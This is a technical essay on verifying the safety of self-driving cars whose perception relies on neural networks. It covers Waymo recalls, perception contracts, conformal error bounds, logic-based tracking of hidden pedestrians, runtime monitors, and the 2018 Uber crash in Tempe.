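On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit is 40 miles per hour. It slowed down and drove into the water, which swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026).

Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) points to a fault in the decision rule. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", and the recall describes the defect as slowing but not stopping after such a detection. A better water detector would therefore not have been enough, because the car had already detected the water and still drove on. Perception may still have contributed, since "potentially" suggests uncertainty about the water's depth. Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

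The company narrowed the operational design domain the same day by changing its maps and weather rules to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles away from fast roads when flooding was likely. In May, NHTSA still listed the final remedy as under development.

Waymo's freeway recall is harder to attribute to a single cause. According to its report, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo had installed new software on every affected car by 29 June, but its cars were involved in eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to AutoSpies. California then barred them from its freeways, and Waymo halted freeway trips throughout the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a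 remedy as of 20 November.

A second recall in November involved a case like that of the woman behind the van. On 8 May a police officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The officer's instruction still applied, although the camera no longer showed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for this on 6 November.

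### Statistics or structure

Those who rely on statistics can point out that nobody proves human drivers safe either. Injury rates measure what the public cares about, and they include harm from causes no engineer thought of. A proof that Waymo's network detects water would have been correct, but it would not have kept the car out of the flood. A count of flooded cars includes that failure whatever its cause. Such statistics are strong evidence about harms as common as injuries when the fleet is large and its software is stable.

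But evidence from driving arrives late. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show before release that a driverless car will cause acceptably few deaths and injuries. A fleet large enough to collect the necessary miles quickly is already carrying passengers and driving near pedestrians. Each new version must be assessed again, and doing that without waiting for new crashes requires examining how the system is built.

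Such structural arguments can greatly reduce the testing required. Suppose a car has a camera and a radar, and it misses a pedestrian only if both sensors do. Three thousand trials of each sensor without a miss show that each misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand. If their failures are independent, the car misses fewer than one in a million, with at least 90% confidence. Testing the two as a single unit would take about three million trials to establish the same limit.

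The saving in trials depends entirely on the camera and radar failing independently. Testing this directly would again take millions of trials, so engineers have to argue for it from physics. The argument is good for glare, because sunlight that blinds a camera does not affect a radar, but poor for a parked van, which can hide a person from both sensors.

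## Can a system be proved safe when its perception cannot?

A proof that the car never hits anyone can assume that the network's errors stay within stated limits and derive from this that the car stops in time. The proof therefore does not need a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. Engineers have to test separately whether the network keeps to those limits.

Mitra and colleagues describe this as an assume-guarantee strategy. Engineers replace the camera and the network in the system model with a relation M(s, s_est), which lists the reports s_est that perception may give for each true state s. They prove that the system is safe for every report M allows (correctness) and gather evidence that the real network's reports satisfy M (conformance). A relation that passes both is called a perception contract.

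Suppose the woman is standing in the road, the network reports her distance, and the car brakes as soon as the reported distance is 7 metres or less. A simple contract limits the error to 1.5 metres:

|d − d_est| ≤ 1.5

Once the true distance d falls to 5.5 metres, the report d_est can be at most 7 metres, so the car brakes. The car travels 28 cm between images, so it takes its first image within 5.5 metres of her while still at least 5.2 metres away. Its braking distance is about 5 metres, so it stops before reaching her.

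The proof still works with a much weaker contract, which requires only that d_est be at most 7 in images taken between 5.2 and 5.5 metres from her. This is enough because every approach includes at least one such image. A network that reports 30 metres when she is 20 metres away breaks the first contract but not the second, and the error is harmless.

A neural network verifier cannot prove conformance to either contract, because both refer to the woman's true distance, which is not an input to the network. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* that conformance cannot be formally proved, because nobody has a formal specification of which images correspond to which true state. Engineers can only compare reports with the true distance where they know it, in a simulator or on a test track with extra instruments.

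Such a comparison can reveal errors that watching for accidents would miss. A drive on a dry road may end safely even though the network made an error that would have caused a crash on a wet one. The contract covers both surfaces, so Astorga and colleagues can detect the error on the dry road.

### Learning a contract from images

Astorga and colleagues start with a controller they have proved safe under perfect perception. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step, such as a limit on a car's distance from the middle of its lane and on the angle between its heading and the lane. A perception estimate is acceptable if the controller can act on it without breaking the invariant. A car centered in its lane and pointing straight ahead can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge.

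A program then learns the contract in a loop. It takes pairs of true and estimated states from labelled images and proposes a decision tree, a formula built from simple comparisons, that allows all of them. An automated reasoner searches for a pair that the formula allows but that would make the controller break the invariant. If it finds one, the program must propose a new formula that excludes that pair. The loop can succeed only if none of the pairs from the labelled images would make the controller break the invariant.

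The team applied this to an electric vehicle that tracks lanes and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops. They then checked the learned contracts against images from further runs and report that the contracts generalised well.

### Landing an aircraft

In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues studied a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. It starts about 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point and 120 metres up. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway.

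Their contract gives a centre and a radius for each true state, and the estimate has to fall within that radius. The team wanted at least 90% of estimates to do so. If a share p̂ of n random samples satisfies the contract, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true share p:

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

where δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. With δ at 0.1%, it takes about 34,500 samples to bring the square root down to one percentage point. The team used 40,000.

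A program then computed every position the aircraft could reach if its estimates satisfied the contract. Whenever any of these positions lay outside the corridor, the program divided the starting positions into smaller sets, dropped lighting conditions in which the estimates were poor, and learned a new contract. Twelve rounds produced a proof for the remaining lighting conditions. Surprisingly, the dropped conditions included some of nearly normal brightness, in which the sun at certain angles made the runway too bright for the network to find its points. Sun at the same angles helped when the surroundings were dimmer.

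Li and colleagues simulated 30 landings in the remaining conditions, and all stayed in the corridor. In the conditions the program had dropped, eight of ten landings left the corridor. From a different set of starting positions, the program reported a counterexample instead of a proof, and all 30 simulated landings from there failed.

The proof assumes that every estimate satisfies the contract, but only 92.4% of the sampled estimates did. In the 30 safe landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates satisfied it, which leaves roughly 14 violations per landing. So the assumption was false in a typical landing. The aircraft still landed safely, probably because a few bad estimates among a thousand hardly affect its path, but that explanation isn't part of the proof. By the 3/n rule, the 30 landings show only that fewer than one in ten fail.

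Hoeffding's inequality also requires choosing the contract before drawing the samples, but the program fits the contract to those same samples. With 40,000 samples this probably makes little difference, and testing the contract on a fresh set would remove the doubt.

The team's other case was a drone that flies through a series of gates. Its perception was so sensitive to conditions that the team lowered the target from 90% to 70%. All 20 simulated flights in the conditions the proof covered were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside those conditions were unsafe.

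### Counting errors instead of limiting them

If no useful limit on a network's error always holds, engineers can model how often the network errs. They start from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gave each answer for each true state. Dividing each count by the total for its true state gives the probability of each answer in that state. Together with the controller and the car's motion, these probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Programs called probabilistic model checkers can then compute the chance that the car ever collides.

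*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter based on papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, applies this to a car that must stop for a pedestrian at a crossing and must not stop otherwise. The probabilities come from a lidar-based detector's results on nuScenes, a collection of city driving recordings. Between 11 and 20 metres away, the detector failed to recognise about a third of the individual pedestrians. But the car needs to detect only one member of a group to stop for it. When the chapter counts only whether the detector reported any pedestrian in that distance band, the failure rate falls to about 22%. This count is too lenient for driving, because detecting a pedestrian on the left counts as a success even if the detector misses one on the right. The chapter therefore also divides each band into patches about as wide as a car.

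The method computes the probability of a sequence of events by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, and this can go badly wrong. Suppose the detector misses a visible pedestrian in 5% of images, and braking fails if it misses her in three decisive images in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125%. If the detector either misses her in all three images or in none, it is 5%, which is 400 times as much. If misses never occur in consecutive images, it is zero. All three detectors have the same confusion matrix.

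The real probability that braking fails is likely to be closer to 5% than to 0.0125%. Three consecutive images, taken within a tenth of a second, show the same coat, van and light, so a miss in one will probably be repeated in the next. If a miss is followed by another miss 80% of the time, braking fails with probability 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2%. Engineers can measure how often misses repeat from labelled video, but not from a table that counts each image separately. The thesis chapter leaves tracking across images to future work.

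Separate matrices for different conditions partly help. With one matrix for fully visible pedestrians and another for half-hidden ones, the model accounts for a woman who is half hidden now also being harder to detect in the next image. But it still treats misses caused by a coat that matches the van as independent from one image to the next.

### Taxiing in bright and dark light

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) analyses TaxiNet, the network in Boeing's experimental taxiing system, using separate matrices for bright and dark images. TaxiNet put the aircraft's heading in the correct one of three ranges for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones.

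The team divided the aircraft's distance from the centre line into five ranges and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. An additional error state covers being more than 8 metres off the line or more than 35 degrees off course. For each kind of light, they computed a matrix of the probabilities of moving from any state to any other in 20 steps. They call 20 steps in one kind of light a scenario, and they can join scenarios by multiplying their matrices. The table gives the worst-case probability of an error over two scenarios if the aircraft is at least 90% likely to start on the centre line and pointing straight ahead.

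| Light in the two scenarios | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled in one matrix | 30.7% |

The pooled matrix models the light as if it could change at random with every step. Its result is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

Engineers may not know in advance how the light will change. If every scenario has an error probability of at most ε from some set of starting conditions, and the aircraft always ends a scenario within that set unless it has already failed, then over k scenarios in any order the probability is at most

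1 − (1 − ε)^k

For bright scenarios alone, Watson and colleagues could use an ε of 1%, which limits the risk over ten scenarios to 9.6%. To cover any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, they needed an ε of 30.6%. This raises the limit over ten scenarios to 97%, which is correct but too high to be of much use.

The same method produced clearer guidance for a model racing car that uses lidar. The car's worst-case error probability was 33.8% over four left turns, 6.9% over four right turns, and zero on straight track of any length. The team recommends taking the absolute figures "with a grain of salt" because the models are coarse. The models also assume that the network's errors depend only on the current state and scenario, so the analysis would still not capture a run of related misses within one scenario.

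### Deriving what perception must do

The methods so far begin with a particular network, but Mitra and colleagues also describe one that begins with the rest of the system. A program models the controller and the vehicle, lets perception report anything, and works out which sequences of reports lead to an accident. The weakest assumption that makes the system safe is that perception never produces one of those sequences. A network can cause an accident in the model if and only if it violates this assumption.

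For the braking example, the weakest assumption would be that the detector detects the woman in at least one of the three decisive images. This condition applies to sequences of reports, so it distinguishes between the three detectors with the same confusion matrix. Engineers could give it to the people who will train the network before any network exists. They can also derive simpler conditions on single reports to use in training and testing.

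However, if a network breaks the assumption even once in ten thousand drives, the proof no longer establishes that the system is safe. Watson and colleagues object more generally that a contract guarantees safety if perception meets it, but does not measure the risk if perception doesn't.

### A network in place of the camera

If a second network generates the images from the true state, as in the competition benchmark with a vehicle ahead, a verifier can prove how the perception network's output relates to that state. Some researchers have extended this to whole systems. Their generator comes from a generative adversarial network, in which another network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. In the model, the generator turns the true position into an image, the perception network processes the image, and the controller uses the result to move the system to a new position.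 A verifier can analyse this whole loop. Mitra and colleagues list several studies that did this for an aircraft following a centre line.

As in the benchmark, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator learned from dry runways, it may never produce a puddle that reflects the sky. Geng, Waite and colleagues note in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) that it is still unclear whether such generators are valid stand-ins, and that closed-loop proofs at the level of pixels are hard to scale.

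### Limits taken from past errors

Geng and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a limit on the next one. Suppose engineers drive the car towards a dummy 99 times and record the largest distance error in each run. They sort the 99 errors, and the 95th smallest is 1.4 metres. In the next run, the largest error will be at most 1.4 metres with a probability of at least 95%. For N runs and a permitted failure probability α, the limit is the error with rank

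⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets round up.

The guarantee requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors, including the new one, is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it falls among the lowest 95 with a probability of at least 95%. The guarantee needs no other assumption about the network or its errors. Since 1.4 metres is within the 1.5 metres that the simple contract allows, the car stops in time in at least 95% of such runs.

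Images from the same run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before, so the example uses one error per run. But then a single bad moment, perhaps far from the dummy, sets the limit for the whole run. Engineers can instead set a separate limit for each image and add up the failure probabilities. With 100 images and a total failure probability of 5%, each limit may fail only 0.05% of the time, and engineers need at least 1,999 runs to compute it. These limits also tend to be so loose that the set of positions the car might reach grows to include a collision.

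Geng and colleagues' method uses the fact that perception errors often depend on the vehicle's state; a camera image may blur at high speed, for example. A search program divides the possible states into regions, each with its own error limit, and another program uses these limits to compute where the vehicle can go, called its reachable set. An earlier version of the method, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), describes a trade-off in which smaller regions have tighter limits but each additional region adds its own chance of failure. When the reachable set spreads over several regions or driving modes, the calculation branches, and the 2025 method merges similar branches to keep it manageable. The reachable sets were much smaller than with limits that vary over time, both on a standard exercise in which a car climbs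 a hill using camera images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar.

Conformal prediction does not reduce the testing needed for very small risks. The rank in the formula exceeds the number of runs, N, unless N is at least 1/α − 1, so a failure probability of one in a million takes at least 999,999 runs. Those runs also come from the complete system. If a new controller steers the car into different states, the old runs are no longer exchangeable with the new ones.

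### Correcting reports on the road

A contract maps the true state to the reports that perception may give. A moving car doesn't know the true state, but it can use the contract in reverse to work out which states are consistent with a report. Under the 1.5-metre contract, a report of 8 metres means the woman is between 6.5 and 9.5 metres away. This range is the preimage of the report, and a cautious controller can act as if she were at 6.5 metres.

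In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) tested a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad by camera. They trained a network to turn each estimate of the pad's position into a region that should contain the true position. On test data, the region missed the true position less than 0.2% of the time. The quadcopter had to switch off its motors within a 10 cm wide box around the pad. It landed safely using the regions but failed without them.

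In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) applied the idea to simulated cars that follow another vehicle and keep to their lane. They trained a network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and reports to return a set of possible true states for each report. A risk function then picks the most dangerous state in the set, such as the one closest to the vehicle ahead, and the controller acts on that state. They proved that the corrected car stays safe if the set always contains the true state and any action that is safe in one state is also safe in less risky states.

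Miao and colleagues tested 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 ended safely. With the neural networks and no correction, only the nine scenarios in clear weather did. With the correction, 33 of the other 45 also ended safely, taking on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. Miao and colleagues traced the remaining 12 failures to moments when the set did not contain the true state. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

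The result also depended on the steering controller. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third, although the roads and weather were the same. Each controller takes the car through different states, and some may tolerate a wrong set better than others.

In these scenarios there was always a vehicle ahead, so the correction only had to determine where it was. The correction would be much harder to apply to the case of the woman and the van. If the detector sometimes misses pedestrians, a woman could be right in front of the car even when it reports "no pedestrian". A controller that always acted on the most dangerous possibility would therefore brake on every empty street.

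### Outside the sampled range

The correctness proof holds in any weather, because it concerns only the controller, the vehicle and M. Engineers who replace the camera can keep the proof and retest only conformance. But conformance was measured on a sample, and Li and colleagues point out that their guarantees make sense only if the distribution they sampled from stays the same in use.

Even a change in how often familiar conditions occur can make the figures invalid, just as it changes a network's overall error rate. A conformal limit that fails mostly at dusk will fail more often in winter. The calculation gives no figure for conditions missing from the sample, such as a scratched lens, and the limit might then hold in nearly every run or in none.

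Engineers can guard against the conditions they have listed. The landing study ends with a map of safe combinations of brightness and sun angle, and an aircraft that can measure both could avoid landing by camera outside those combinations. This does not help with conditions missing from the list, and Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the factors that matter most.

The woman being hidden behind the van is one of the listed conditions, and a contract can cover it only by allowing the perception system to report "no pedestrian" while she is hidden. The controller must then be safe whether or not anyone is there. It could pass the van safely by slowing to 15 km/h, which cuts the stopping distance from 5 metres to about 1.6, provided nobody steps out less than about 2 metres ahead. But unless the car could keep track of pedestrians it had already seen, it would have to slow down for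 every parked van, including those nobody had walked behind.

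## How can written knowledge check what a network reports?

A car that keeps track of the woman after the van hides her can slow down for that van in particular. To keep track of her, it needs facts, such as "a pedestrian was here in image 39", and rules about what follows from them. The network supplies the facts and people write the rules. The rules can also expose mistakes, because if a set of reports contradicts them, at least one report or rule is wrong.

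Researchers write such rules in several languages. Description logics suit statements about kinds of things and their relations, answer set programming suits rules with exceptions, and temporal and spatial logics suit statements about motion.

### Kinds and relations

An ontology is a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a domain. Loesch, Dumontier and Celebi, in *A Scoping Review of Neurosymbolic Reasoning over Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*, describe its usual division into two parts. The TBox holds general statements and the ABox holds facts about individuals. A small TBox for street scenes could be

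Pedestrian ⊑ Person
Pedestrian ⊓ Vehicle ⊑ ⊥
Person ⊓ ∃pushes.Bicycle ⊑ Pedestrian

The sign ⊑ means "every … is a …", ⊓ means "and", and ⊥ is the empty class, so the second line means that nothing is both a pedestrian and a vehicle. ∃pushes.Bicycle is the class of everything that pushes at least one bicycle, so the third line means that every person who pushes a bicycle is a pedestrian.

Suppose the ABox contains Person(a), Bicycle(b) and pushes(a, b). A reasoner derives Pedestrian(a), although no component reported a pedestrian. If another component adds Vehicle(a), the reasoner finds a contradiction, but it can't determine which fact is wrong.

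More expressive description logics allow "or", general negation and counting, but reasoning in them takes more computation. Standard description logics don't allow exceptions, so a statement about pedestrians applies to all of them. This makes it awkward to write that a pedestrian behind a van stays there unless something indicates that she has left.

### When the detector reports nothing

Suppose the detector reports a van and no pedestrian. A description-logic reasoner can't conclude from this whether anybody is behind the van, because it makes the open-world assumption that a missing fact is unknown. A flight's passenger list, by contrast, relies on the closed-world assumption that a missing fact is false, so anyone who isn't on the list is assumed not to be on the flight.

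Neither the closed-world nor the open-world assumption works for the whole street. Under the closed-world assumption, the system treats the woman as absent when the van hides her. Under the open-world assumption, no list of detected objects rules out further ones, so the system can never establish that the road is clear and the car can never drive.

Engineers can instead close the world only where the camera has an unobstructed view. In answer set programming, this takes one rule:

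```
clear(A,T) :- visible(A,T), not occupied(A,T).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". Area A is clear in image T if the camera can see all of it and the program cannot derive that something occupies it. The area behind the van is not visible, so the program doesn't derive that it is clear. Another rule can limit the car's speed near such areas.

The rule still depends on the detector. When the woman's shoulder comes into view, the detector gives its box a score of 0.41, the software discards the box, and the program derives that the road in front of the bumper is clear.

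### Three explanations for a missing pedestrian

When a pedestrian disappears from the list of tracked objects, a program can look for explanations through abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to what could explain it. *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2019) presents a system that does this for street video. Another object may be hiding the pedestrian, the pedestrian may have left the camera's field of view, or the detector may have missed them.

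A simplified program for the woman and the van could be

```
1 { hidden(P,V,T) : overlaps(P,V,T) ;
    left(P,T) ; missed(P,T) } 1 :- lost(P,T).

:- left(P,T), not at_edge(P,T).

behind(P,V,T)   :- hidden(P,V,T).
behind(P,V,T+1) :- behind(P,V,T), image(T+1),
                   not emerges(P,V,T+1).

#minimize { 1,P,T : hidden(P,V,T) ; 1,P,T : left(P,T) ;
            3,P,T : missed(P,T) }.
```

The first rule requires exactly one explanation for each lost person P and allows "hidden" only if the person's predicted position overlaps a vehicle V. The second rule has nothing before its `:-`, so it rules out any explanation in which someone leaves the picture without being at its edge. The next two rules keep a hidden person behind the vehicle until there is evidence that she has come out. In the first-order version of this rule, somebody had to supply the fact that she had not come out, but here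 `not emerges` is true by default. The last statement gives each explanation a penalty.

In image 40 the woman's box is missing, her predicted position overlaps the van, and she is far from the edge of the picture. The input is then

```
lost(woman,40).  overlaps(woman,van,40).  image(40..45).
```

Without the costs, the solver returns two answer sets, which are sets of facts that fit the rules. In one, she is hidden behind the van in images 40 to 45. In the other, the detector missed her. With the costs, the solver returns only the first, because its cost is 1 and the second's is 3.

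The car should consider every answer set, not only the explanation with the lowest penalty. The person is close to the road in both answer sets, so the car should slow down. If she were at the edge of the picture, there would be a third answer set in which she has left it. A cautious controller would still slow down, because she is near the road in at least one of the three. Solvers can compute what holds in every answer set and what holds in at least one, so engineers can choose how cautious each decision should be.

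The program can also help when she comes out. Engineers could add a rule that lowers the threshold for a pedestrian score from 0.5 to 0.4 next to a vehicle that somebody has gone behind. The fragment with a score of 0.41 would then count, and the car would brake two images, or about half a metre, earlier. The threshold would stay at 0.5 next to any other van, so the rule would cause few extra false alarms.

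But the program has only three explanations. If the woman gets into the van, it will keep reporting that she is behind it until somebody adds that explanation. It also can't account for a pedestrian who was already behind the van when it came into view, so a car that passes other vans at full speed could hit someone hidden behind one.

### From toy program to street video

The full system repeats a similar calculation for every image. A detector supplies the boxes, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting motion, estimates where each tracked object should now be. The solver then matches predictions with boxes, favouring pairs that overlap strongly, and allows a track to pause only if one of the explanations fits.

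*Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) gives an example of a car passing behind a bus. In image 235, the detector's box for the bus overlaps the bus's predicted position by 88% and the car's by 3%. The solver assigns the box to the bus, pauses the car's track and infers that the bus hides the car. In image 268, a car appears on the other side, and the solver resumes the old track instead of starting a new one.

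The system can also predict where a hidden object will reappear by extending its last known motion, and warn if the object will soon be in front of the car. In the running example, a woman walking at 5 km/h takes 3.6 seconds to pass a 5-metre van. If she starts running at 8 km/h once hidden, she reappears after 2.3 seconds, more than a second earlier than predicted. A car should therefore slow down as soon as she disappears.

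Suchan and colleagues tested the system on street recordings from KITTI and on two collections of crowd videos, MOT 2017 and MOT 2020. They measured tracking accuracy as

1 − (missed objects + false reports + identity switches) / labelled objects

An identity switch occurs when the tracker assigns one object's identity to another or gives a new identity to an object it has already tracked. Each cell below gives the figure without abduction, then with it.

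| Collection | Accuracy | Missed objects | False reports | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars | 45.7% → 50.5% | 11,182 → 10,439 | 785 → 1,311 | 1,097 → 165 |
| KITTI, pedestrians | 28.7% → 32.6% | 6,119 → 5,477 | 1,261 → 1,899 | 539 → 115 |
| MOT 2017 | 41.4% → 46.2% | 60,164 → 54,421 | 4,877 → 5,195 | 779 → 800 |
| MOT 2020 | 49.5% → 50.7% | 531,529 → 537,427 | 5,271 → 4,120 | 36,560 → 17,658 |

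Accuracy improved everywhere, but for different reasons. For KITTI's pedestrians, the system missed 642 fewer but made 638 more false reports. These changes almost cancel out, so nearly all of the improvement came from fewer identity switches. The extra false reports probably occur when the system keeps following someone who is no longer there. On MOT 2017, the whole improvement came from fewer missed objects.

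Fewer identity switches help in the case of the woman and the van, since the car has to recognise that the person who comes out is the one who went in. However, the evaluation measures only tracking, not how often "hidden" was the right explanation or the warnings were right. The evaluation also compares the system only with a version that lacks abduction, so an ordinary tracker with a longer memory might do as well.

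The solver was fast enough for most street scenes, processing 33.9 images a second on KITTI. On artificial scenes it took 31 milliseconds per image for 10 objects, 62 for 20 and 512 for 50. The papers' measurements for 20 objects work out to 16 images a second, although both papers claim 30. With 50 objects, a car at 30 km/h would travel more than 4 metres before the solver finished one image.

### Rules about motion

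Engineers can also check the network's reports without trying to explain them. Timed Quality Temporal Logic was designed for rules about labels and scores over time. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) quotes an example: if an object counts as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, it should remain a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 for the next five images. Written out, this is

∀t ∀x: cyclist(x, t) > 0.7 → cyclist(x, t+k) > 0.6 for k = 1, …, 5

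A runtime monitor checks such rules while the system operates. If the network reports a probability of 0.8 for one image and 0.3 for the next, the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor needs no labels, because the rule compares the network's reports only with each other. For the same reason, the alarm doesn't show which of the two reports is wrong.

A similar rule for pedestrians would raise a false alarm whenever a van hid somebody. It needs an exception for pedestrians whose predicted position lies behind another object, and writing that exception requires a language that can describe how boxes overlap. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) present such a language, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*. It combines operators for space and time, and some of its checks work without ground truth. They also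 identify a part of the language for which a program can check recorded data in polynomial time, so the computing time doesn't grow exponentially as recordings get longer.

Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) present *PerceMon*, a monitor for checks during driving that accepts specifications in Timed Quality Temporal Logic with added spatial operators. They connected it to the CARLA simulator and ROS, a widely used software framework for robots, and used it to monitor object detectors and trackers.

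### The woman with the bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was travelling at about 45 miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
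|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

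Whenever the software changed her class, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. It lacked the rule that an object with a new label is still the same object.

The software also predicted an object's path from what that kind of object usually does. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross there only if it had continuously classed the person as a pedestrian, and it never classed this woman as one. The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

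A monitor could have detected the problem from the labels alone. If a rule had allowed at most two changes of class per second, the alternation between "vehicle" and "other" would probably have broken it by 2.7 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 50 metres away. The car could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within the software's own limits on braking. But classes often change harmlessly, and a car that braked hard for each such alarm would endanger the traffic behind it. Uber was already so concerned about false alarms that its software delayed emergency braking for one second after detecting an imminent collision, which in Tempe happened 1.2 seconds before the impact.

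Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through a version from September 2018 and reported that this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before. Uber ran this test itself. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions.

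The missing rules were only part of the cause. The person supervising the car had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the collision. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency brake, which avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations Volvo simulated. The NTSB's list of contributing factors includes Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of the people supervising the cars, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

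### Rules for checking labels

Rules like these can also check labels people have drawn. If a pedestrian has a box in images 38, 39, 41 and 42 but not in 40, an annotator probably forgot to draw it. When programmers apply such a check to a network's output, they sometimes call it a model assertion.

Size is another useful check. The formula h = f·H/d, which gives the height of a person's box in pixels, can be rearranged to give the person's height in metres:

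H = h·d/f

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box 40 pixels high around a person 20 metres away implies that the person is 0.8 metres tall. That could be a small child, but the box or the distance could also be wrong. A program can measure how often each height occurs in the existing labels and send the rarest cases to a person for review, so nobody has to choose a limit by hand. Learned observation assertions are based on this idea.

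Simple rules found the tens of thousands of errors in the railway dataset, but rules are weakest against systematic errors. If annotators regularly leave out the shoulder and leg of a person coming out from behind a van, the check for missing boxes won't flag the omission, because it has to allow for hidden people. A learned limit has the same weakness, since whatever is common in the labels counts as normal.

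### Operating conditions and traffic law

An ontology can also describe the operational design domain. For example,

Scene ⊓ ∃road.MappedStreet ⊓ ∃rain.(NoRain ⊔ LightRain) ⊑ Covered

where ⊔ means "or". The open-world assumption is helpful here. If the rain sensor fails, the reasoner cannot derive that the scene is covered, and the car can treat it as outside its domain. With a closed world and a rule that excluded only heavy rain, a broken sensor would look like dry weather.

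Uber's software enforced only part of its domain. It could not be switched on outside the streets the company had mapped, but the people in the cars had to watch for heavy rain and snow themselves.

Ontologies can also help programs guess what a detector has missed. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a method that turns driving scenes into networks of facts and predicts missing objects from their context. Its first guess was right in 87% of cases on real driving data. Such a guess could justify checking the image again, but knowing that similar streets usually contain pedestrians doesn't show where a particular pedestrian is.

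Traffic law already provides many written rules, and researchers have translated some of them into logic. Manas and colleagues describe versions of German motorway rules in temporal logic. They also describe later work on right of way and traffic lights at junctions. Another team used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to formalise several traffic rules and verify the one about safe distances.

Some temporal logics also measure how far a driver is from breaking a rule. If the rule sets a minimum distance d_min, the margin is d − d_min, where d is the actual distance. If a perception contract limits the error in the reported distance to 1.5 metres, a reported margin of at least 1.5 metres guarantees that the car is obeying the rule.

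Traffic laws can conflict, as when a car has to cross a solid line to avoid hitting someone. Engineers can rank the rules in what researchers call a rulebook, so that the car breaks the less important one.

Some traffic rules can reveal perception errors. If the network reports green lights for two crossing streams of traffic, it has probably misread one of them. But formalised law mainly prescribes what the car itself must do, and using it to predict what others will do is risky. The woman in Tempe, for example, crossed where signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing.

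### Errors that break no rule

Consistency checks can't catch an error that the network makes consistently, because the rules can use only what the network reports. If the network reports the woman as a traffic cone in every image, her class never changes. If it never reports her at all, there is no lost track to explain.

On KITTI, abduction reduced the number of missed pedestrians by about a tenth, from 6,119 to 5,477. The system still missed roughly half of the labelled pedestrians.

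Errors in detecting other objects can also mislead the solver. If the detector misses the van, nothing overlaps the woman's predicted position, so the only explanation left is that the detector missed her. The program still keeps her in memory for the moment. If the detector reports a van that isn't there, the program may keep a pedestrian in memory as hidden behind it long after that person has walked away.

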